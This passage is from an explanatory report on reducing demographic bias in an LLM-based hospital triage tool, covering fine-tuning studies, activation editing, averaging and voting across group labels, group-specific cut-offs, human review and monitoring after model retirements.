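Pairing each record with a copy that changes the patient's sex doesn't fully solve this if both copies keep the nurse's level. With equal numbers of urgent men and women, the model would learn to catch about 84% of each, and half of the narrowing of the gap would come from missing more urgent men. The correct levels should instead come from the blind reviews or later outcomes that the developer uses to measure accuracy.

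The examples used for fine-tuning can strongly shape the result. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Afterwards, the model recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones.

The researchers then tried to change this by altering the original model before fine-tuning. They applied a debiasing method, added random noise, and replaced the pretrained weights with random ones. The gaps between men and women after fine-tuning barely changed. Across all versions, a 10% rise in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's success with women relative to men. A reduction in the original model's bias typical of the debiasing method was associated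 with a change of only 0.5%.

Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation didn't help either. Steed and colleagues point out that the counts are only a proxy for the bias, because removing some biographies doesn't change how the others describe men and women. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated the experiment with BERT, a similar model. Balancing failed again, but deleting the 75 words that the model associated most closely with "he" and "she" shrank the gap in every occupation.

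The original model's bias may still matter to a triage developer. Both studies used small models that only sort text into categories, and hundreds of thousands of examples can overwrite much more than a few hundred can. With a small debiasing set, more of the original model's behaviour will probably survive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found for cognitive biases. The studies are better evidence that equal numbers of men and women don't make a training set fair than that the original model's bias is unimportant.

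### Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less fair

A developer might fine-tune for some unrelated reason, such as getting summaries in the hospital's preferred format, and change the model's biases by accident. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, measured this in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on ordinary conversations and compared four light methods, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small number of extra ones:

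- LoRA adds small matrices to the model's large ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the study's setting would train about 33,000 new numbers instead of adjusting 16.8 million.
- IA³ learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals.
- Prompt-tuning puts learned numbers in front of the prompt, where they act like extra words.
- P-tuning is a more elaborate version of prompt-tuning.

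The fairness test used multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. In one, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". A second version adds details that make the answer clear.

Across 235 tuned models, fairness fell overall, and a quarter of the models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on the unclear questions. No method consistently reduced bias. IA³ performed best, with no significant decline on any fairness measure, followed by LoRA. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning reduced fairness the most.

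The effect also depended on the starting model. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear average change, while a quarter of the tuned Llama 3 models lost at least 30 points on the unclear questions. Training on computer code instead of conversations also reduced fairness, so the problem isn't limited to chat data. The risk may be somewhat higher than these figures indicate, because Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 models that had stopped working properly. However, a hospital would be unlikely to use a model that broken.

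These results favour LoRA or IA³ for developers who can choose the method, but customers of a provider's service usually can't choose. Google's guide describes an "adapter size" setting, which suggests that its service uses something like LoRA.

### Fixing one bias can worsen another

Deliberate debiasing also has side effects. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models of similar size. They turned 3,847 questions about men and women into 7,694 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For example, when a question was unclear, "not answerable" was the preferred answer and "the female teacher" the rejected one. They tested the models on new gender questions and on questions about nine other characteristics.

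Average accuracy across clear and unclear questions rose for every characteristic in every model. The results differ when the two kinds of question are considered separately, as these figures for Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Questions about | Correct when the answer is unclear (before → after) | Correct when the answer is clear (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69.6% → 89.4% | 87.3% → 97.9% |
| Race or ethnicity | 68.5% → 80.1% | 95.0% → 98.5% |
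| Disability | 50.8% → 46.8% | 88.3% → 97.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 73.4% → 67.8% | 86.1% → 98.6% |
| Physical appearance | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |

The decline for physical appearance is the most reliable of the three. It also occurred in the other two models, at 11.0 points in Mistral 7B and 2.4 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. The declines for disability and sexual orientation were significant only in Llama, and neither would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The study made 27 such comparisons on unclear questions and did not correct for their number.

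One possible explanation is that the training made the models more likely to name a person, because half of the training questions had a definite answer. The gender examples also taught them when not to name anyone, but perhaps only on questions about gender. The study measured accuracy rather than the direction of errors, so its results don't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. A triage tool with the same problem would treat men and women more equally but guess more often about a disabled patient whose record is incomplete.

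After fine-tuning, the developer should therefore test every group it cares about, not only the one in the training set, and report results for borderline patients separately. It should also fine-tune a second copy on the same records without the added pairs. If both copies improve equally, the pairs weren't the cause. As in the earlier tests, all versions of one patient's record should stay in the same set.

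None of these experiments involved clinical decisions, and the test questions were far simpler than a hospital record. A hospital would need to measure both accuracy and bias itself, before and after retraining the model.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

Fine-tuning of commercial models is becoming harder to buy. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is withdrawing, sets out a closure in three stages:

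- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July 2026, it also shut out those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new training jobs from everyone else.

Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. A company that starts building a triage tool now can't fine-tune through OpenAI. Customers already had few models to choose from. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer noted that only versions of GPT-4.1 were available for training on sample answers.

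AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* that customers could fine-tune this small model in one region, Oregon. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, AWS retired the model in Oregon on 10 September 2026, and requests to it there now fail. Sagar Shankaran, founder of CallSphere, wrote earlier in 2026 that the Bedrock service was the only supported way to fine-tune Claude. If he was right and nothing has replaced it, there is no longer a supported way to do so.

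Google still offers the service, and its guide uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. In June, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed 3.5 Flash among the supported models but, despite its headline, not 3.5 Pro. Developers should check Google's current list before planning around a particular model.

Microsoft (2026) offers fine-tuning of both OpenAI's models and open-weight ones through its Foundry service. However, customers had to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by 31 March 2026, and Microsoft plans to switch off tuned versions of GPT-4o a year later. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1, which customers can tune either with LoRA or by adjusting all the weights.

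The cloud companies' support for open-weight models may prove more dependable. A developer who trains such a model and keeps a copy of the weights can move to another supplier if the service closes. With a commercial model, the developer keeps only the training examples and has to repeat the training and every test on its replacement.

### Editing the model's internal signals

An open-weight model also allows activation editing, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs. These signals are lists of numbers, one for each word, that the model recalculates at each layer. Google's small Gemma 2B model has 18 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per word. These numbers can reveal a person's race, even when the only clue in the text is a name.

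Karvonen and Marks tested a version of this method on the hiring prompts where anti-bias instructions had failed. To make the steps easier to follow, the example here uses invented values and a signal of only two numbers.

1. Run the model on many short texts, some with typically Black names and some with typically white ones, and average the signals for each group. Suppose the averages are (5, 8) for Black names and (2, 4) for white names.
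2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4). Divide by its length, 5, to get the direction for race, (0.6, 0.8).
3. Measure how far each average lies along this direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For Black names, this is 5 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 9.4. For white names, it is 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.4. The midpoint is 6.9.
4. When the model reads a new application, measure its signal in the same way and move it along the direction until it reaches 6.9.

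As a formula, with v for the new signal, u for the direction, b for the midpoint and v · u for the measurement in step 3:

edited signal = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose an application with a Black name produces the signal (6, 6). It measures 8.4 along the direction, which is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (5.1, 4.8). The same application with a white name produces (3, 2). It measures 3.4, which is 3.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8), and the model now has the same signal, (5.1, 4.8), for both candidates. The edit doesn't change differences at right angles to the direction, so a candidate with more experience can still look different.

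In a real model, the effect of a name won't lie exactly along one direction, so some difference will remain. Karvonen and Marks also adjusted for how much each number normally varies, did the same for gender, and applied both edits to every word at every layer.

In four open-weight models, the edit always reduced the gaps between groups to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. Without it, the racial gap was up to 11 points. The directions came from short, invented decisions, yet they worked on real résumés with realistic employer details. They also reduced the gaps linked to colleges, a proxy that deleting names would miss.

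The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general ability across many subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown little bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit didn't achieve fairness by accepting or rejecting everyone. Moving signals to zero instead of the midpoint worked for two of the models in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

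For triage, the developer should probably edit race but not sex, because moving every patient to the midpoint between male and female would hide the same medical information that redaction does. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still recognises urgent patients in each group, so even the race edit needs a clinical test.

The experiment covered only candidates who were Black or white and male or female. A hospital would also want to protect patients of other races, homeless patients, and patients with a psychiatric history. The race edit may also have no effect on dialect bias, because a model can respond to dialect without inferring race.

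### When the edit doesn't carry over

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They searched Gemma 2B's signal for a 500-dimensional part that carried race, rather than a single direction. They trained the search on pairs of university applicants, looking for a part they could swap between two applicants to get the decision the model would have made with the names swapped. At the best layer, the swap worked for up to 85% of pairs.

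They then replaced each applicant's values in that part with the average over all races. On their scale from 0 to 50, Gemma's bias fell from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Its acceptance rates rose by only 5 percentage points in admissions and 2.3 in hiring. Deleting the part reduced bias in admissions further, to 2.60, but made the model reject every job applicant.

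The researchers next took the part they had found using admissions and tried it in other settings.

| New setting | Bias score (before → after) | Average acceptance rate (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 → 2.67 | 66% → 70% |
| Applicant's details in a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | 41% → 4% |
| Race stated in the application | 22.32 → 4.83 | 54% → 74% |

Only the transfer to hiring clearly succeeded. With a bulleted list, the model rejected nearly everyone, so the lower bias score means little. When the application stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire signal reduced bias almost as much, to 5.05, so finding the part of it that represented race had added little. The method worked even less well on Llama 3.2 3B, where it cut bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring and didn't transfer usefully to new settings.

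Karvonen and Marks may have got better results because their models were four to thirteen times as large as Nguyen and Tan's, or because they edited every word at every layer rather than one word at one layer. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A change from sentences to a list was enough to make an edit fail, so a hospital that changes the layout of its records should repeat its bias tests.

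### What the developer takes on

Activation editing doesn't work through an ordinary API, so the developer has to run the model's code. A single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 27 billion weights, which takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But an emergency department never closes, so the developer also needs spare machines, security updates and staff who can fix a fault at night. Running the model this way can keep patient records on computers that the hospital or developer controls.

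The developer also becomes responsible for safety measures that a provider would otherwise maintain. Taraghi and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to each of four models before any fine-tuning. Llama 3 responded safely to 94% of them, but Mistral 7B, which has no "moderation mechanism" according to its documentation, responded safely to only 55%. Among the fine-tuning methods they tested, P-tuning made the models less safe in all 11 categories of harm, while LoRA and IA³ each made them safer in six. A triage tool for nurses will get few requests for malware, but a version that patients can type into needs its own filters and tests.

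The largest drawback may be lower accuracy, because switching to an open-weight model rules out the strongest commercial ones. Suppose a commercial model identifies 92% of urgent cases among men and 88% among women, while an edited open-weight model identifies 85% for both. The open-weight model has no gap, but it misses more urgent cases among women than the commercial model does.

The developer can find out by running three versions on the same held-out records: the commercial model with the best redaction and instructions, the open-weight model with the same treatment, and the open-weight model with the edit added. The difference between the second and third shows the effect of the edit, and the difference between the first and second shows any performance lost by changing models. If the edited model catches at least as many urgent patients in every group as the commercial one, the company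 still needs to determine whether it can keep the edited model running safely. If it catches fewer, the developer should keep the commercial model and try to correct its answers instead.

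## Correcting the answers: voting, thresholds and human review

A developer that keeps using a commercial model can still correct its answers after the API returns them. The triage tool's software can combine several answers for the same patient record, change the score at which a patient counts as urgent, or pass the answer to a nurse who may overrule it. None of these methods requires access to the model's weights or internal signals.

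### Averaging over group labels

The software can stop a label such as race from affecting the result by sending the model a copy of the record for each possible label and averaging the answers. Suppose the model puts the probability that a patient needs an urgent referral at 0.62 when the record lists the patient as white and 0.50 when it lists the patient as Black. The tool uses the average, 0.56, whichever label the original record had.

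As a formula, with f(x, g) for the model's probability when the record x carries the label g, and K for the number of labels:

F(x) = [f(x, g₁) + f(x, g₂) + … + f(x, g_K)] / K

The software fills in every label for every patient, so the patient's own label has no effect on F(x). Two records that differ only in that label get the same result, apart from random variation between runs.

Averaging does not remove the effect of proxies, because they are part of x. If one patient's notes say "reports severe pain" and another's say "claims severe pain", every copy of the second record contains "claims", so the averages might be 0.56 for the first patient and 0.48 for the second. Averaging also keeps any mistake the model makes under every label. If nearly all patients with the first record need a referral, 0.56 is too low for all of them.

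Averaging can also make the results more equal by withholding a referral from a patient who needs one. If the tool refers patients who score 0.60 or more, it would have referred the white patient but not the Black one before averaging, and would refer neither afterwards. The developer should therefore check how many urgent patients the tool still refers, and may need to lower the cut-off.

Averaging only makes sense for labels that shouldn't affect the decision. Averaging over sex would hide medically useful information, just as redaction does.

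Each label multiplies the number of calls. Four racial groups and three kinds of insurance make 12 copies per patient, so a department with 200 patients a day would need 2,400 calls. At the highest price that Young and Matthews paid in their pain audit, these would cost about $5 a day. Using full hospital records would cost more. The calls can run at the same time, so the nurse waits only for the slowest one.

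### How well voting has worked

When a model returns a category instead of a probability, the software can use the most common of several answers. In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang tried this on medical exam questions. They wrote up to 12 versions of each question by combining four racial groups with three genders. They measured disparity as the largest difference between any two groups in the share of correct answers.

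For one small model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, the disparity fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on a set of four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 22.9%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model this inaccurate is no use in a hospital, so the result is weak evidence about whether voting would make a usable tool fairer.

Voting also accounts for only part of that improvement, because Ji and colleagues added it to other filters that had already brought the disparity down to 0.09 and accuracy up to 21.3%. The remaining disparity of 0.07 is odd, because if all versions of a question get the same voted answer, every group should get the same questions right. Perhaps the groups' scores came from different questions, or the researchers held separate votes within each group.

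### Teams of models that discuss a case

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping they will correct each other. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion removes racial bias. They built 20 teams by combining each of five open-weight models with each of four communication patterns. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first assessed a patient separately, then read some or all of the others' answers in two rounds of discussion. One more model call used their final answers to set the triage level.

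Each team assessed 120 real emergency cases three times, in versions that differed only in the patient's race. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent on average than the white versions, and in the other three the averages were equal. The teams' average gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 triage levels. If every change were by one level, that would be a net difference of two to seven patients in every 100.

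The 60 runs are not independent, because they share the same cases and the same five models. All five models also leaned this way before any discussion. The study is good evidence that discussion doesn't remove a bias that all the copies share, and it gives a plausible reason. In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies gave the white version level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but after one round of discussion the two that had matched the white version's level switched to level 2.

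Discussion didn't always produce the consensus that the study emphasizes. Agreement on the triage level rose in 16 of the 20 teams, but fell in four of the five teams in which each copy saw only the previous copy's answer.

Corrections at the end of the process had little effect. Wang and colleagues added a fairness instruction to the final call, and separately removed all mention of race from it. Each change shifted the gaps by at most about 0.02 levels, because the earlier answers already contained the bias. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. In a rerun with two of the models, the copies also explained their answers. In the runs where the two versions got different levels, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race.

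Two simple methods reduce the gap to zero by design. One removes the patient's race from every copy of the record, and the other averages the final decisions across versions that differ by race. On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, neither changed the average error by more than 0.04 levels. Removing race needs no extra versions, so averaging is hard to justify unless the removal makes the model less accurate.

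The researchers prefer to give each copy a different racial label and let the copies discuss the case. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others' answers. That gap is the remaining disagreement among the copies, not the difference in how the team treated patients. Every patient gets the same five labels, so the label can't affect the final answer, whether or not the copies talk. Discussion increases the number of calls to 16 per patient. In the ordinary teams, it clearly improved accuracy for only one model, Mistral Small, whose average error fell from 1.04 to 0.93 levels.

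### Different cut-offs for different groups

If the tool produces a numeric score, the developer can change the score at which a patient counts as urgent. Suppose the developer tests the tool on past records of 400 men and 400 women, and 100 patients in each group were actually urgent. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways to set this score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Cut-off | Urgent men caught | Urgent women caught | Men wrongly marked urgent | Women wrongly marked urgent |
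|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for everyone | 88 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 45 of 300 | 33 of 300 |
| 60 for men, 52 for women | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 45 of 300 | 54 of 300 |
| 52 for everyone | 94 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 72 of 300 | 54 of 300 |

The tool's sensitivity, the share of urgent patients it catches, is 88% for men and 78% for women at a cut-off of 60. Lowering the women's cut-off to 52 closes the gap but causes 21 more false alarms. Lowering it for everyone narrows the gap to six points and also catches more men, but it causes 48 more false alarms, which could slow care for the sickest patients.

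Recalibration corrects the scores themselves. A probability is well calibrated if, among all the patients who get a score of 0.40, 40% turn out to be urgent. Suppose this holds for men, but 50% of the women who score 0.40 turn out to be urgent. The developer can then correct the women's scores:

corrected odds = original odds × 1.5

A score of 0.40 has odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.50. A single cut-off of 0.50 on the corrected scores therefore includes women whose original score was 0.40 or higher and men whose original score was 0.50 or higher. Recalibrating by group amounts to using a different cut-off for each group on the original scores.

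Even when scores are well calibrated for both sexes, a single cut-off can miss a larger share of women's emergencies than men's. This can happen if women's emergencies are harder to recognise from the record, because more of them will then get middling scores.

Both methods need more than most API products have:

- **Numeric scores.** A model that answers only "level 3" gives the developer nothing to adjust. The developer can ask for a number, but the model may use only a few round ones. It can also run the record many times and count how often the answer is "urgent".
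- **Outcomes.** The developer needs reliable outcomes for many past patients. With 100 urgent patients of each sex, the ten-point gap in the table has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Reducing that to five points would take more than 400 of each.
- **Group labels.** The software has to know each patient's group when it applies the cut-off, even if the model never sees it. Sex is usually on record. Race is often missing, and some patients belong to more than one group.

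A new cut-off also can't improve how the model ranks patients. If the model gives many seriously ill women lower scores than healthy women, a lower cut-off will mostly add false alarms.

### Is it fair to use different cut-offs?

Setting cut-offs by group means that two patients with the same score can get different care because of their sex or race. Many people would call that discrimination, and some laws prohibit it. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. That provision doesn't cover triage, but broader laws against discrimination in health care might, so a developer needs legal advice before it sets cut-offs by group.

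Supporters reply that the same score doesn't mean the same need when the score is biased. In the recalibration example, a woman with a score of 0.40 is as likely to be urgent as a man with 0.50. Using one cut-off for the original scores would require women to be sicker than men to get the same care.

The argument for recalibration depends on accurate outcome data. If doctors have underdiagnosed women's heart attacks, the records will understate how many women needed urgent care, and recalibration will build that error into the tool. Doctors also once used the same argument to defend the race terms in kidney and lung formulas.

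Sex-specific cut-offs are easier to defend in triage, where sex already has legitimate medical uses, provided that reliable outcome data support them. For race, a better option would be to lower the cut-off for everyone or find the part of the record that causes the gap. Any new cut-off needs a final test on held-out patients.

### Do reviewers notice biased advice?

A nurse who checks every answer could in principle catch any bias that remains. Experiments give little reason to rely on this.

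Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent.

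Without AI advice, clinicians showed no significant difference in how often they chose to call the police for African American and white men. In a separate group of clinicians who saw recommendations from a deliberately biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African American man as for a white man. If they called the police for 30% of white men, for example, they would call for about 40% of African American men. The odds ratio for participants who weren't clinicians was 1.55, so medical training did not appear to reduce the model's influence.

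The effect can be larger in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI advice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that the candidates were equally qualified men of four races, and that participants picked white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was racially biased, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

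Warning reviewers about bias may not stop them from following a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had no AI, some had a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as often as others followed the fair system.

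Both systems had limited influence, as participants chose the applicant a system strongly favoured only about 55% of the time. But professionals using the biased system favoured men, while those without AI tended to favour women. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with AI as without it. A reviewer can therefore fail to remove bias from a biased tool's answers, and can also add bias to a fair tool's answers. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

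Another common proposal is to show reviewers how a model reached its answer. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. A normal model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, but deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, which could reveal that it was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Even with the heat maps, the biased models lowered accuracy by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

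One trial was more encouraging. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. The doctors answered questions about the case, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. But the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions didn't vary with the patient's race or sex. The trial shows that good advice can help both groups equally, at least in one case. It doesn't test whether doctors notice bad advice.

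A biased tool may also do more damage than an equally biased colleague. Nurses differ in their judgements, so their errors partly cancel out across a department, but one tool pushes them all in the same direction. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* found in simulations that highly biased advice did the most harm when it was also consistent. Averaging makes a tool more consistent, so it could strengthen the effect of any bias it doesn't remove.

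### Describing the patient instead of recommending a level

How a tool presents its answer may affect how readily people follow it. Adam and colleagues showed some participants a flag, such as a note that the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence", instead of a recommendation to call the police. Among clinicians who saw the biased model's flags, the odds ratio for African American men was 1.12, which was not significant.

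The evidence does not firmly support the researchers' conclusion that flags let people keep their unbiased judgement. Only 79 clinicians saw the biased flags, and the plausible range for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.65, includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. Flags also have less influence when the model is right. An unbiased recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74, compared with 1.57 for an unbiased flag.

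A triage tool could leave the urgency level to the nurse. It would list the pulse, the blood oxygen and the time since the pain began, and quote the line of the record that supports each guideline criterion. The nurse can check these items in seconds, but checking a rating of "level 3" would mean reassessing the patient.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers some support for narrow tasks of this kind, although it comes from law. Reviewers checked debt collection filings against separate requirements, such as whether the file contained a sworn declaration and the debtor's address. Across 155 cases, accuracy on these items was equivalent between the racial and gender groups to within two percentage points. However, reviewers tended to rely too much on the AI when it was wrong.

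A description can still steer the reader. *Owning Decisions* argues on philosophical grounds that descriptive tools don't provide neutral information, and the one-sided care summaries that Rickman found are an example. The developer should therefore test whether the tool leaves out important facts more often for some groups.

### Sending doubtful cases to a nurse

The tool can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. A simple warning sign is that the copies of a record used for averaging, which have different racial labels, get different urgency levels. The software can then show no level and prompt the nurse to do a full assessment.

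In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested how clinicians respond to such a system. They gave 259 clinicians real cases of respiratory failure, in which a patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For six more patients, half of the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

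| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld heart failure prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have heart failure, especially when the screen still showed a prediction for pneumonia. The researchers had made everyone confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction didn't mean the condition was absent.

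Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians, who may have done better for other reasons.

The test favored the system because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, while a real tool would have to estimate which of its answers are wrong. Withholding may be easier in triage, where the tool gives one level per patient, so a nurse wouldn't see some predictions for a patient and not others. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which withholding a single answer did reduce the harm from a faulty AI. Their own study tested wrong advice in general and didn't compare groups of patients.

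The developer should count how often the tool withholds its answer for each group. If it withholds answers for 5% of men and 15% of women, women will more often wait for a full assessment. Disagreement between copies can't reveal an error that the model makes under every label, so some confident answers will still be wrong.

### Limits on what the tool may do

Some ways of using a tool limit the harm a biased answer can do. The nurse could assign a level first, and the tool could then alert the nurse only if it rates the patient as more urgent. It would never advise moving a patient down the queue. It might still raise fewer alerts for one group, and the extra alerts would lengthen the queue, so this design needs to be tested separately.

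The hospital can also switch the tool off for patients it handles badly. If the tool still underrates people with a psychiatric history after every other correction, the software can send those patients straight to a nurse. That removes the tool's bias, but the patients also lose any benefit the tool brings, and the nurses have their own biases.

Before relying on review, the hospital should test the nurses and the tool together. Nurses could assess some past cases without the tool and others with it, and the developer could deliberately set the level too low in some of the cases with the tool. If nurses corrected 40 of 50 such errors for men but only 30 of 50 for women, review would leave twice as many dangerous errors for women, even though both groups started with the same number.

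## After launch: model changes, monitoring and legal responsibility

A triage tool that passes every test before release can become biased later without its developer changing the code. The provider may replace the model, the hospital may start seeing different patients, or someone may update the guidelines that the tool searches. Any of these changes can undo a bias correction, so the developer has to keep testing for as long as nurses use the tool.

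### When the provider retires the model

Providers withdraw models on their own timetable. The table lists OpenAI models that researchers have tested for bias, with dates from the August 2026 and November versions of OpenAI's retirement list.

| Model | Tested by | Notice given | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Lee and colleagues (triage) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
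| GPT-4.1 Nano | Young and Matthews (triage) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| GPT-5 | Horiuchi and colleagues (radiology) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o | Karvonen and Marks (hiring) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Young and Matthews (pain) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

A developer that chose o3-mini because it did well in Lee and colleagues' test had to replace the model by 23 October and cannot use that result to judge GPT-5.6 Sol.

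OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and its schedule lists no reason. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 from GPT-5.6 Sol in August to GPT-6.1 Sol by November.

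A provider can also shut down its testing tools. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced the closure of Evals, a service that stored customers' test sets and scored models on them. It planned to make existing tests read-only on 31 October and shut the service down on 30 November. Its service for storing reusable prompts was due to close the same day. A developer that kept its bias tests and anti-bias instruction only on OpenAI's systems had to move both within six months. It's safer for developers to keep the test records, correct answers, scoring code and all past results in their own storage.

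### Fixing the version and rerunning the tests

OpenAI gives many models both a general name and a dated one, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The general name may later point to a newer version, so the developer should request the dated one and log it with every answer, along with the settings, the prompt and the version of the guidelines. The developer's software can automatically check a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's API.

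Using a dated model name doesn't hold constant everything the provider controls. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third-party model can also influence when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If a provider tightened its self-harm filter, for example, the triage tool might return no triage level for more patients with a psychiatric history. The developer would notice only if it counted these failures by patient group.

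A small daily check can catch unannounced model changes. Suppose the tool assesses the same 100 invented records every night. If repeat runs normally give a different answer for 9% of records, about nine answers will differ from the night before. More than 18 differences would be very unlikely by chance, and would be a reason to run the full set of bias tests.

The developer should also run the full tests before any planned model change, comparing the old and new models while both are still available. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. For triage, the comparison should include the gap between groups and the share of urgent patients the tool identifies in each group.

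Each correction needs its own retest, because it may work differently on the new model. In Young and Matthews' triage audit, the same anti-bias instruction narrowed Gemini's gender gap but widened GPT-4.1 Nano's. Cut-offs need retesting too. If a new model scores every patient ten points higher, a cut-off of 52 will mark as many patients urgent as a cut-off of 42 did before.

The developer usually can't return to the old model after the provider shuts it down, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to keep one running. A second model that has already passed the tests is a better fallback. If the developer doesn't have one, nurses may have to triage without the tool until it is fixed.

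### When patients and records change

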